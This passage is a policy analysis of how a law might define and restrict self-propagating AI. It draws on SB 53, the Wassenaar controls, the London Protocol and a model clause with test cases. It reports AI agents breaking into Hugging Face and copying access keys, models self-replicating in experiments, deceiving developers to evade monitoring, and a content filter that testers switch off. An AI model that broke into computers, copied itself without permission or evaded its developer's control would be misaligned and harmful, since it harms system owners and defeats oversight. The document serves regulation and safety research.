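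The reference to permission excludes ordinary software such as office updaters. The penalty depends on the effects. A first offence that causes no "injury" carries a fine of up to $5,000, a year in a county jail, or both. If the offence causes injury, meaning it damages data or systems or locks out their users, the maximum fine doubles and a longer sentence becomes possible. Victims can also sue for their losses, including the cost of checking whether anything on their computers has changed.

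Several words in the statute would cause trouble in a case about AI:

- *Designed.* With a general-purpose model, a prosecutor would have to rely on the prompt or on the software that turned the model into an agent.
- *Knowingly.* OpenAI did not know about its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face until afterwards, so apparently no person knowingly introduced the program that the agents ran there.
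- *Instructions.* The statute defines a computer program as instructions "and related data", but a contaminant only as instructions. A defence lawyer could argue that a model's weights are data.
- *Owner of the information.* If an agent copies freely licensed weights onto a stranger's idle computer, the owner of the weights may well have given permission. The stranger has not. Other parts of section 502 prohibit using a computer without permission, but a new law should refer to the computer's owner from the start.

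### Deaths, damage and evading control in SB 53

California's SB 53 covers developers based on training compute, but what they must assess and report depends on a system's effects. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

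Most of these incidents must cause actual harm to count. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. If a model installed itself on ten thousand strangers' computers and nobody was hurt, its developer would not have to report it on either ground.

One kind of incident requires no harm, only that a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Behaviour during a test designed to bring out such deception does not count. This is the only part of the definition that might have applied to the July incident. The exception for tests may not have helped OpenAI, because its test measured hacking skill rather than deception. Whether the definition applied would also depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had just found a way out.

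SB 53 looks ahead as well. Large developers must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", which has three elements:

1. There is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to the harm.
2. The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
3. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

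All three must be present, so a model that evades control without endangering many people or much property does not pose a catastrophic risk under this definition. This requirement is easy to misread, and the summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists evading control beside the casualty figure, as if either were enough.

A damage threshold that applies to a "single incident" works poorly for a system that spreads. If a self-copying system did $300 of damage to each of four million computers, the total would be $1.2 billion, but the developer could argue that this was four million small incidents over several months. A drafter can prevent that argument by writing the definition to add together all harm from copies that descend from one release.

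"Evading the control" of a developer also assumes that the developer had control. Once a company has published a model's weights, it has no control left for the model to evade. The phrase therefore fits a system that escapes, but is a poorer fit for one that nobody can recall.

The casualty figure was a political choice. It was more than 100 people in an earlier California Assembly committee analysis, and legislators later halved it. An imprecise forecast does limited damage under SB 53, because the law does not ban models that pose a catastrophic risk. Companies face penalties of up to $1 million per violation for faults such as failing to report an incident or breaking their own published plans. Under a ban, the same forecast would determine whether a company could release its product.

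### A broad effect and a short list: the London Protocol

In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering, such as adding iron to seawater to feed plankton. The Centre for International Law's *2013 Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* (2013) defines marine geoengineering as a deliberate intervention in the sea that is intended to manipulate natural processes and has "the potential to result in deleterious effects".

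The word "potential" excludes little, since almost anything people deliberately do to the sea might cause some harm. The words "may affect biodiversity" in decision X/33 are similarly broad. The definition continues "especially where those effects may be widespread, long lasting or severe", but the word "especially" leaves milder effects in the class.

Annex 4 narrows the scope by listing the only activities that governments must prohibit. It lists just one, ocean fertilization, meaning human activity intended mainly to stimulate the growth of plankton and other organisms at the bottom of the food chain. The annex excludes ordinary fish farming and artificial reefs, and it allows permits only for legitimate scientific research.

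As of August 2026, the amendment was not in force and had nine acceptances, the latest from May 2025, according to *Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) explains that two-thirds of the protocol's 55 parties, or 37, must accept it. Until then, the parties rely on resolutions from 2008 and 2010, under which ocean fertilization other than research "should not be allowed".

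The parties have also found it hard to lengthen the list. In October 2023 they stated that four more techniques could each have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, and that anything beyond legitimate research should be deferred. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which hosts their meetings, reports this statement in *LC 45 LP 18* (2023). By the parties' own finding, those techniques meet the general definition, but annex 4 includes none of them. When the parties discussed adding techniques in 2024, the United Kingdom objected that changing an amendment before it was in force would cause confusion and might discourage other countries from accepting it. A year later the parties were still considering draft definitions of the techniques, according to an IMO statement.

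Even the IMO describes the list misleadingly. Its *Marine geoengineering* calls annex 4 a "positive list" of permitted methods, from which "only those proven safe may proceed". The amendment itself applies the new prohibition to the listed activities and leaves others to the protocol's older rules on dumping. A company that wants to add crushed alkaline rock to the sea would reach opposite conclusions from the two texts. An AI law with a list should state, in the sentence that introduces the list, whether it contains what is forbidden or what is allowed.

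### What a chemical is for

The Chemical Weapons Convention instead relies on intended use. In the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), toxic chemicals are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty and held in types and quantities that fit those purposes. A chemical is toxic, however it was made, if its action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

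This rule, the general purpose criterion, covers chemicals that a list would miss. Industry uses chlorine very widely, and it is not in the treaty's schedules, the lists that help inspectors decide what to check. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* notes that people have recently used it as a weapon. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* adds that the criterion is meant to cover toxic chemicals that people may develop in future.

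Intention is hard to prove, but the condition about types and quantities helps. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this condition the "principle of consistency". A water company can explain why it has several tonnes of chlorine, but a hospital could not justify several tonnes of nerve agent by saying they were for research.

An AI law could similarly restrict every system that can install working copies on other people's computers, unless someone keeps it for a permitted purpose and in a way that fits that purpose. A security firm could justify running such a system on 20 isolated machines, but it would struggle to justify running 5,000 agents with access to the open internet.

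The criterion is weaker for AI for two reasons. One copy of a self-propagating system could become thousands, whereas a small stock of chlorine stays small. The condition should therefore limit which computers the system can reach as well as how many copies its owner starts with. A legitimate purpose also does not prevent accidents. OpenAI was doing security research when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and a law based only on purpose would have permitted the test.

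The criterion can also cover too much. In *Bond v. United States*, prosecutors stretched a definition from the Chemical Weapons Convention to fit a neighbourhood quarrel.

### How many copies each copy leaves

Forecasting whether a system will spread requires an estimate of how many successors each copy leaves:

R = b × T

Here *b* is the number of new unauthorised copies each running copy makes per day, and *T* is the average number of days before someone removes a copy. As with a gene drive, the number of copies keeps growing only if *R* is above one.

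Suppose each copy makes 0.3 new copies a day. If copies survive for two days on average, each leaves 0.6 successors, so 100 copies lead to 60, then 36, then about 22, until none remain. If copies survive for five days, each leaves 1.5, and 100 copies lead to 150, then 225, then about 338. The number of copies grows when average survival exceeds 1 ÷ 0.3 days, or three days and eight hours.

To turn generations into days, assume that copying and removal both happen at random but steady rates. The expected number of copies then changes by a factor of e^((*b* − 1/*T*)*t*) over *t* days:

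| Average survival | Successors per copy | 100 copies become, after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.6 | Fewer than 1 |
| 3 days | 0.9 | About 37 |
| 4 days | 1.2 | About 450 |
| 5 days | 1.5 | About 2,000 |

The AI system is the same in every row, and only the speed of the defenders differs. A law restricting "systems likely to spread without limit" would cover this system if administrators took five days to remove a copy, but not if they took two. If copies survived for 12 days, the time OpenAI took to discover what its agents had done in July, each would leave 3.6 successors on average.

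A line of copies that dies out can still do harm. If someone launches 1,000 copies and each copy leaves 0.6 successors on average, the line will produce about 1,500 more before it dies out. A definition that covers only systems that multiply without limit would miss all of them.

Whether a system spreads also depends on luck. Even when copies survive for five days on average, defenders may remove the first one before it has copied itself. Under the assumptions behind the table, a line that starts from one copy has a two-thirds chance of dying out, compared with less than 2% for a line that starts from ten. Two developers could therefore make the same mistake with the same system, and a law based on actual harm might penalise only one of them.

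A legislature can remove some of this uncertainty by fixing the survival time. For example, it could require testers to assume that every copy lasts five days, and restrict any system that would leave more than one successor under that assumption. The developer could calculate the result before release. But the definition would then be mostly a capability test, with a threshold based on the assumed effect.

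### What an effect-based rule gains, and when it comes too late

A rule about effects applies regardless of technique. For example, a law that makes someone liable for software that runs on other people's computers without permission can apply to the program that OpenAI's agents installed at Hugging Face, which a clause on copying weights would not cover. Such a law also does not restrict harmless copying by a backup tool or a group of sub-agents, because neither intrudes on anyone.

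The main objection to this approach is that the first proof that the law applies may be irreversible harm from a system that nobody can recall. In Palisade Research's experiment, a model spread through computers in several countries in under three hours, while SB 53 allows 15 days for most reports. Damages can pay for cleaning infected computers, but they can't retrieve published weights.

Liability can still prevent harm if developers expect to pay for it. It deters a large company more than volunteers who publish a model under false names, and no company could pay for the worst outcomes. Liability also requires proof of who caused the harm. If one company publishes a model, a second trains it to break into computers, and a user launches it, each can blame the other two. SB 53's phrase "materially contribute" lets them share responsibility, but a court would have to decide how much each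 contributed.

Developers also need to know whether the law will cover a system before they build it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to its definitions of frontier models and developers, and to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check this. A definition based on future harm would do badly on both counts. That may be why the legislators used computing power to decide who was covered and referred to effects only in the duties.

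### Likelihood tests, presumptions and lists

A law can apply earlier if it covers harm that has not happened yet, but it must specify how likely the harm has to be. The London amendment requires only a "potential" for harm, and SB 53 requires a "foreseeable and material risk". New York's RAISE bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum described it in 2025, required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

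A release with a 2% chance of killing 1,000 people clearly has the "potential" for harm. It probably also poses a "foreseeable and material risk", although a court would have to decide whether 2% is material. Death is not a "probable" consequence in the ordinary sense. "Probable" is too demanding a test for permanent harm, because it could allow a release with a 40% chance of disaster. "Potential" is too broad, because it might cover nearly every capable model. SB 53's wording, "foreseeable and material risk", is the best of the three for a restriction, and a regulator could make it more predictable by publishing examples of risks that count as material.

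Forecasts will often be too uncertain to meet any standard. If each copy of a system makes 0.1 to 0.5 new copies a day and survives for two to five days, it leaves 0.2 to 2.5 successors. As with an unclear test score, the outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof.

A presumption assigns the burden of proof. Under a similar rule in Annex 5 of the London amendment, the government must not consider an activity further if there is not enough information to determine its likely effects, so missing evidence counts against the applicant. An AI law could presume that a model will spread if it passes a replication test, and let the developer rebut this by showing that each copy would leave fewer than one successor on average under standard conditions.

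The rule can be circular for ocean research, because scientists may need to run an experiment at sea to learn its effects, but need to know the likely effects to get a permit. This is less of a problem for AI developers, who can build a closed network with realistic defences, start one copy of a system, and count how many more appear. The result would still depend on how well the network imitated the real world, so a presumption based on it should leave a safety margin.

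Lists give developers the most certainty, because developers don't have to predict any harm. An AI law could forbid specific acts, such as publishing the weights of a model that has passed a replication test, or launching an agent with instructions to copy itself onto other people's computers. But a list covers only what somebody has already thought of, and the London parties have yet to add some techniques they consider dangerous.

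A legislature can make up for a short list of banned acts by keeping developers liable for harm from unlisted acts. A developer that released a new kind of spreading system through an unlisted act would not have broken the ban, but it would still have to pay for the damage. The law should also state that an act's absence from the list is no defence to a claim for that damage. Otherwise developers would have a reason to look for dangerous unlisted acts.

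## Writing the clause and its exemptions, and testing it on cases

Almost any definition covers some harmless activity, so most restrictions need exemptions. Badly written exemptions can leave a law restricting the people it was supposed to help. This happened with hacking tools under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among what were then 41 countries on which weapons and dual-use technologies should need an export licence.

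### The "intrusion software" control

During the Arab Spring, repressive governments used Western spyware against dissidents. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to control exports of such tools, as Hinck recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018). The group's decisions are not binding, so each member puts them into its own export rules.

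The members defined "intrusion software" as a program built or altered to hide from monitoring tools or get past a computer's protections. It also had to either extract or change data, or make a "modification of the standard execution path of a program or process" so that that program or process followed instructions from outside.

They controlled the tools around intrusion software, including products specially made to create, deliver, operate or communicate with it, and the technology for developing it. They did not require a licence for the intrusion software itself, apparently because researchers need to exchange samples of malicious code.

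In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed adding this text to American law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. The bureau confirmed that the rule would cover penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses. It would also cover unpublished research on vulnerabilities.

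The bureau received almost 300 comments, many of them from computer security professionals. Privacy International, which had campaigned for controls on spyware, complained in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the draft lacked clear protection for security research. The department withdrew the rule. American negotiators failed to get the international text changed in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017.

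| Words agreed in 2013 | Defensive work they covered | Change in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| "Modification of the standard execution path" | Security patches, antivirus programs, some firewalls | The words stayed, but a new note excludes authorised updates |
| "Operation" of, or "communication with", intrusion software | Penetration-testing tools and other products that interact with it | "Command and control" replaced these words |
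| Technology for the "development" of intrusion software | Sharing details of vulnerabilities and sample attacks | New notes exclude "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" |

The wording about the execution path caused the most basic problem. In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (2014), Bratus, Capelis and colleagues pointed out that much ordinary software changes how other programs run. For example, engineers use Microsoft's Detours library to patch and monitor programs. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by changing how the operating system ran.

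The word "standard" also made intention part of the definition, although the definition was supposed to describe only what software could do. *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (Bratus, 2015) argues that a program's standard path can only mean the path its programmers intended, which nobody can reliably work out from the code. Security patches and attacks both make a program do something its programmers did not originally intend.

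The members had expected some of these problems and had exempted debuggers, copy-protection software, tools for tracking lost equipment and a few other products. Bratus and colleagues objected that security software combines many techniques, so a short list of products would always leave out useful tools. The student competition iGEM did better by basing an exemption on what made the work harmless, which was that the cells could not reproduce sexually.

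The 2017 exemptions also have conditions. The update exemption applies only if the owner or administrator of the receiving computer authorises the update, and only if the updated software is not itself intrusion software or a controlled tool for it. Without the second condition, a company could deliver spyware and call it an update. "Vulnerability disclosure" means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, so selling the same information to a spy agency would not normally qualify.

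The United States adopted the repaired text in an interim rule (Federal Register, 2021) that took effect in March 2022 (Mohawk Global, 2022). The rule also lets companies export the controlled tools to most destinations without a licence. They lose this exception if they know, or have reason to know, that somebody will use the tool against a computer system without authorisation from the system's owner, operator or administrator. The bureau estimated that about 1,010 shipments of the newly listed items a year would qualify for the exception and about 50 would need a licence.

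The repair was incomplete because the members never changed the definition of intrusion software, and Hinck doubted that the new exemptions would help security tools used for anything other than disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to incidents. The repair also came late, in 2017, after every other member had put the 2013 wording into its national rules, according to an opinion article in The Hill by a member of the American negotiating group. A similar repair would be harder now because Russia has blocked updates to the list since 2022, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes.

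An AI law should not copy the American export rules' exemption for published software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that the rules do not apply to publicly available software. This protects open research, but in an AI law it would exempt anyone who published a model's weights, even though publishing them makes recall impossible.

### A model clause

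The clause below is an illustration and does not come from any law or bill. Its purpose is to stop AI systems from running on computers without the owners' consent. The numbers in it are examples.

#### Deciding which models need a test

> 1. Anyone who trains or modifies an AI model must have it tested before giving its weights to others. If its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, they must also have it tested before letting it act on the internet.

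This first filter is easy to apply because a developer knows both facts in advance. The rule on sharing weights is meant to cover models like Qwen3.6-27B, which can spread but is probably below the compute threshold.

People publish many small models, and testing all of them would waste effort. The regulator could waive the test below a certain size, but the limit would have to be low. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested.

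Exempting models of up to 1 billion parameters might be safe for now. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) gave a model of that size three rules and a list of three devices it could control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening's trial proves little, but a model that makes this kind of mistake is unlikely to break into a server.

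#### The capability test

> 2. This law covers an AI system if, in the regulator's test, it installs a working AI model on a computer without permission in at least 30% of attempts, and the new copy can do the same. It also covers any system that someone failed to test under paragraph 1. "AI system" means a model and the software that runs with it.

The words "a working AI model" cover a system that installs a model other than its own, as Claude Opus 4.6 did. The requirement that the copy "can do the same" excludes systems that can install themselves only once.

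The last sentence deals with a conventional worm that carries a small AI model. Zhou and Freeman describe an "AI worm" that takes its weights with it or downloads them again from a public website. If the regulator tested the model alone, it might fail every replication test, while the worm's ordinary code spread it.

The regulator would still have to choose the targets, and that choice could decide the result. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in a third of its attempts against Palisade's vulnerable servers. But Zhou and Freeman report that models with up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the separate steps on cheap devices but make mistakes when completing the whole sequence. A regulator should therefore test on both servers and cheap devices, and treat a pass on either as enough. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

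The test also has to establish how long a copy lasts. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for self-replication, grades a model's ability to make copies separately from the copies' ability to persist. A regulator could count a copy only if it is still running after the computer restarts. That would exclude systems whose copies disappear immediately, but it could also exclude a system that spreads faster than people restart their machines. Counting any copy that lasts long enough to make another would fit the purpose better.

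Testers should switch off the provider's content filters. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a filter blocked the test request to Anthropic's Opus 5.5, even though the model had already written a working replicator for the same project. The filter is useful, but it belongs with the developer's other safeguards, which the next paragraph of the clause covers.

#### The restricted acts

> 3. Nobody may give the weights of a covered system to anyone they cannot reliably get the weights back from. Nobody may run a covered system outside contained conditions, meaning conditions in which the operator keeps the weights secure and can detect and stop the system before it runs anything on a computer without permission.

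Paragraph 3 restricts what people do with a covered system, much as decision 14/19 attached conditions to introducing gene drive organisms. A company can still build, study and sell access to a covered system, but it has to watch what the system does. Content filters, limits on internet access and automatic monitoring would all help it meet this requirement.

The word "before" makes the requirement strict. OpenAI's July 2026 test would not have met it, because the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in only afterwards.

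A company might reasonably believe that its controls would work and be wrong. A legislature could allow fines in such cases without proof of intent, and reserve prison sentences for people who knew that their controls were inadequate or ignored an obvious risk.

#### Permission

> 4. Permission means that a computer's owner or administrator agreed to let the system run there after someone explained in plain language what it would do. Having a password or access key is not permission.

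The requirement for an explanation comes from Bratus and colleagues, who proposed replacing the term "intrusion software" with a definition covering software that sends data out of a computer without "informed permission". A user or administrator would have to give that permission explicitly, through an interface that made clear what the software would do and who would receive the data. In an AI law, this would stop a company from getting consent to host an AI agent through a clause buried in a free game's terms of use.

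The term "administrator" includes someone who rents a computer from a cloud company. Otherwise, the renter would have to ask the company each time an agent started.

The sentence on passwords is there because a computer normally treats anyone with the right password as authorised. OpenAI's agents copied passwords and access keys during the July break-in, and a lawyer could argue that software using a valid key had permission.

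#### Exemptions

> 5. Paragraph 3 does not apply to someone who:
>
> (a) gives a covered system to a safety tester who keeps it in contained conditions and deletes it afterwards;
>
> (b) makes a backup that they can delete and that nobody runs; or
>
> (c) starts extra copies on computers whose owners or administrators have given permission, and can stop all of those copies.

The exemptions describe conditions and do not name products. Labelling a spreading program "backup" would not exempt it, because the copies would be running. A new kind of scaling software would qualify without an amendment if it met the conditions in (c).

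Most safety research would not need an exemption. Saxton reports that Zhou and Freeman ran their replication test behind a firewall on eight emulated Android devices, and that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. Such a test complies with paragraph 3 because the model cannot reach anyone else's computer. Exemption (a) matters when a developer sends a model's weights to an outside laboratory, which governments may want it to do.

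Researchers also would not need an exemption to publish their findings, because the clause does not restrict information. The Wassenaar members controlled the technology for developing intrusion software and then had to exempt the conversations that defenders depend on. Leaving information out avoids that problem, but the clause then cannot stop anyone from publishing instructions for building a spreading system.

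### Ten test cases

A drafter can test the clause on cases before anyone votes on it. The answers below are right if the law's purpose is to stop AI systems from running on computers without permission.

| Case | Should the law restrict it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Someone releases a classic computer worm with no AI in it | No | Computer crime law already covers it |
| A cloud service starts more copies of a model when traffic rises | No | It owns or rents the computers |
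| An agent starts sub-agents on its owner's account | No | The owner agreed and can stop them |
| A prompt makes email assistants send it on to their users' contacts | Yes | It uses other people's assistants without their agreement |
| A developer publishes a small model that fails replication tests | No | It cannot spread by itself |
| A developer publishes a strong model that passes | Yes | Once somebody starts it, it can spread without further help |
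| A third party fine-tunes the strong model and publishes the result | Yes | The new version may spread better than the one the regulator tested |
| A company offers a frontier model that passes, but keeps it on its own monitored computers | No | The company can stop it before it spreads |
| Testers let a frontier model copy itself across a sealed network | No | All the computers are theirs |
| A thief steals the frontier model's weights and runs them on rented computers | Yes | Nobody is monitoring the model any more |

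The worm and the prompt, which both spread without permission, are the most debatable cases. Courts already know how to apply computer crime law to a worm. But they might not treat an email in ordinary English as "computer instructions", the term California uses, so the prompt may need a new rule.

Schuett's tests of over-inclusion and under-inclusion then become a simple count. The combined clause competes with four simpler definitions:

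- *Capability:* any AI system that passes a replication test.
- *Training process:* any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.
- *Release process:* any model whose developer has published the weights.
- *Effect:* any software or instructions that have already run on other people's computers without permission.

Some cases need more detail to give a definite result. We assume that the cloud service runs a model that was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations and fails replication tests, and that the sub-agents run on a frontier model that passes them. We also assume that the strong open-weight model is about the size of Qwen3.6-27B and falls below the compute threshold.

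| Definition | Wrongly covers | Wrongly leaves out | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Sub-agents, monitored frontier model, sealed test | Prompt | 4 |
| Training process | Cloud service, sub-agents, monitored frontier model, sealed test | Prompt, strong open-weight model, fine-tuned version | 7 |
| Release process | Small open-weight model | Prompt, stolen weights | 3 |
| Effect | Worm | Strong open-weight model, fine-tuned version, stolen weights | 4 |
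| Combined clause | None | Prompt | 1 |

The capability definition covers nearly all the dangerous systems regardless of what people do with them, so it also covers a sealed safety test. The definition based on effects allows someone to publish a dangerous model, because it applies only after the model has spread.

The compute threshold does worst on these cases, partly because someone controls most of the large models in them. It would work better as a trigger for testing, which is its role in the combined clause.

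The count weights every error equally, but missing a model that nobody can recall is much worse than requiring an unnecessary test. The cases also do not reflect how common each situation is. The release-based definition wrongly includes only one case in the table, but in practice it would restrict thousands of harmless models.

The combined clause is also harder to apply, which the count does not measure. A developer can check a compute threshold in a few minutes, while applying paragraph 2 requires a laboratory, a set of targets and an argument about what counts as an attempt.

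The combined clause does not cover the prompt, because the prompt has no weights and installs no model. Widening paragraph 2 to cover "instructions that spread" would risk including an email that asks an assistant to forward the agenda to the whole team. A separate rule could prohibit sending instructions that make other people's AI systems pass those instructions on without permission. An assistant whose user lets it forward agendas would have that permission.

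### Cases that the clause was not written for

A low error count on these ten cases is weak evidence that the clause works, because its wording was chosen with them in mind. Drafters should get new cases from someone else, preferably someone who wants to get around the law.

One such case is a student who runs a covered open-weight model at home. If the law came into force tomorrow, Qwen3.6-27B would still be on many private computers, and paragraph 3 would apply to everyone who runs it. A student who uses it only to summarise lecture notes complies, because a model that can only write text cannot install anything. But if the student connects it to a command line and the internet to help with programming, and leaves it working overnight, the student breaks the law even if the model only fixes bugs, because nobody can detect and stop a break-in before it happens.

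The clause wrongly covers this case, and probably many like it. The drafter could change paragraph 3 so that private users break it only if they tell a covered system to spread or if they ignore clear signs that it is spreading. Developers would still have to meet the stricter standard. The change would leave some accidents unpunished, but it would avoid treating ordinary programmers as offenders.

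A company could also divide the system into parts. It might publish a model that fails the test and let a separate firm publish the software that makes the model good at breaking into computers. Neither company has released a covered system, but a user who combines the model and the software has one. Paragraph 1 requires a new test only when somebody trains or modifies a model, which the second firm has not done. The drafter could extend that paragraph to anyone who publishes software designed to make a model install copies of AI models on other computers.

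This extension would bring back part of the Wassenaar problem. Security firms write software that directs models to attack their clients' networks, and some of it would fit the description. Just Security warned that regulators applying the 2013 controls would struggle to restrict commercial spyware without also restricting automatic updaters and information about vulnerabilities. Like the rest of the clause, the new words would therefore need to cover only copying that happens without permission. Even then, a firm might have to show that its tool checks for permission before installing anything.

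### If the purpose is to preserve recall

Suppose the legislature is more worried about mistakes nobody can undo, so its purpose is now to ensure that somebody can withdraw any AI system that turns out to be seriously dangerous. Suppose also that the small open-weight model cannot replicate but gives useful help to people who want to make a toxin.

Two of the right answers change. The law should now restrict publication of the small model, because its developer could not withdraw it after learning what it can do. The law no longer needs to cover the prompt, which can act only through email assistants, because the companies that run those assistants can block it.

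The other eight answers stay the same, though sometimes for different reasons. The monitored frontier model is acceptable because the company can switch it off, whether or not it could spread. The strong open-weight model belongs in the restricted class because people would keep copies of it, even if it never copied itself.

| Definition | Errors if the purpose is to stop spread | Errors if the purpose is to preserve recall |
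|---|---|---|
| Capability | 4 | 4 |
| Training process | 7 | 7 |
| Release process | 3 | 1 |
| Effect | 4 | 6 |
| Combined clause | 1 | 1 |

The release-based definition improves most and now misses only the stolen weights. The combined clause still makes one error, but a more serious one. It lets the developer publish the small model because paragraph 2 tests only for replication.

A drafter would repair the clause for this purpose by adding other serious harms to paragraph 2, such as substantial help with making weapons that could kill many people.

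The exemptions would need to change too. A backup that nobody runs does not spread, but it is one more copy to find if the developer has to withdraw the model. Exemption (b) should therefore require a record of where every backup is. Exemption (a) becomes riskier because the weights could leak from any outside tester, as LLaMA's did after Meta shared them with approved researchers. Testers could instead work on the developer's computers, which would preserve the developer's ability to recall the model but make the testers more dependent on the company they are checking.

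A legislature that wants both protections should write two rules, each with its own test. A single definition that joins the tests with "or" would restrict the small model, but it would also impose the containment rules in paragraph 3 on everyone who already runs it, although those rules are meant for systems that can break into other computers.

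## Who settles borderline cases and updates the definition

A clause that relies on 10²⁵ training calculations and a 30% success rate will need new numbers within a few years. Someone must also decide cases the wording does not settle, such as the student whose coding agent runs overnight. Legislators can make these decisions themselves, put the details in an annex that is easier to amend, delegate the decisions to a regulator, or leave them to judges.

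### Statute, annex, regulator or court

If the definition is in the statute, only the legislature can change it. Companies get a stable text, and elected representatives answer for what the law forbids. But amending a statute is slow. The European Union's top court ruled in July 2018 that the rules on genetically modified organisms applied to gene-edited plants, and the European Commission proposed new rules five years later. Most of them will apply from July 2028.

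An annex is part of the law, but legislators can make it quicker to amend than the rest. An annex therefore suits numbers and lists, which go out of date sooner than principles do. But an annex changes slowly if its amendment procedure is slow, and the parties to the London Protocol are still discussing which ocean techniques to add to theirs.

A regulator can act within weeks and employ people who know how to test models. But unelected officials then decide what counts as an offence, and a company planning a two-year project cannot be sure what the rule will be when the project ends.

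Constitutional law also limits delegation. Legislators in the European Union may delegate only "non-essential elements" of a law. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges should not accept an agency's reading of a statute just because the statute is ambiguous, though Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term. An American AI law should state that the regulator sets the pass mark, because a judge might otherwise decide what "capable of self-propagation" means.

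Courts settle a question only when somebody brings a case. The French groups in the gene-editing dispute sued in 2015 and waited three years for the European ruling. Judges have long experience interpreting words such as "permission" in computer crime cases, but they are badly placed to decide how many attempts a model should get at a hacking test.

| Who decides | Speed | Certainty | Legitimacy |
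|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature, in the statute | Years | High, until the technology changes | Strongest, because elected members vote |
| Whoever may amend an annex | Months to years | High for numbers and lists | Depends on who votes and who can object |
| Regulator | Weeks to months | Lower, because the rule can change quickly | Weaker, unless the statute sets limits and allows appeals |
| Courts | Years, and only after a dispute | Low before a ruling, higher afterwards | Strong on the meaning of words, weak on policy |

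A statute restricting self-propagating AI could state its purpose, list the restricted acts, define permission and set the penalties. An annex would contain the compute threshold and the pass mark. The regulator would choose the test targets and classify individual models, and courts would hear appeals.

### How the biodiversity treaty tried to watch new technology

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed in 2018 that they needed regular "horizon scanning" of synthetic biology, meaning a search for new developments before they are widely used. They set up a process for this in 2022, in decision 15/31, according to the campaigning organisation Third World Network. A group of experts from several disciplines then assessed five topics, including the use of AI in synthetic biology.

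The parties scaled this work back two years later. The preamble to the Convention on Biological Diversity's decision 16/21 mentions the horizon scanning, but the first paragraph after the preamble is about the "urgent need" to give developing countries skills and technology. The parties created a new expert group to list the benefits of synthetic biology, look at the possible effects of recent developments, and advise on a plan for sharing technology. They did not expressly continue the 2022 process, according to Third World Network, and the monitoring continued at a smaller scale.

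The new group met in Montreal in May 2026 and reported to the Convention on Biological Diversity that it was unclear which applications counted as synthetic biology under the operational definition. The parties had accepted that definition in 2016 as a starting point for discussion, and in the ten years since, nobody had been given the job of ruling on borderline cases.

Government delegates then met in Nairobi and, on August 1, sent a draft decision to the full conference. The draft had many square brackets, which in UN drafts mark words that some governments do not accept. Paragraph 8 of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026) would establish another expert group, while an alternative paragraph states that a new group is "not necessary". The delegates also bracketed a sentence saying that the treaty lacked a clear way to identify new developments and assess their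 effects.

Eva Sirinathsinghji and Lim Li Ching of Third World Network list the governments on each side in *CBD* (2026):

| Position on a new expert group | In the meeting | In advance statements |
|---|---|---|
| For | Egypt, South Africa, Tanzania | In Europe: the European Union, Belgium, Germany, Lithuania, Sweden, Switzerland. In Latin America: Colombia, Cuba, Mexico, Peru. In Africa: Morocco, South Africa, Tanzania. In Asia: Japan |
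| Against | Argentina, Panama, Zimbabwe | Argentina, Australia, New Zealand, Panama, Zimbabwe |

Panama argued that the group was neither useful nor a responsible use of resources, and Argentina did not want new tasks or obligations. Supporters wanted the group to develop a method for assessing benefits and harms, so that governments would not have to rely on developers' claims. Sirinathsinghji and Lim describe the opponents as a limited number of countries resisting robust assessment. *CBD SBSTTA-28*, by Target Malaria, a project developing gene drives, instead emphasises how often delegates defended case-by-case, evidence-based decisions. Both organisations have a stake in the outcome, but their accounts are compatible, because a government can favour judging each product separately and still see no need for permanent monitoring of the whole field.

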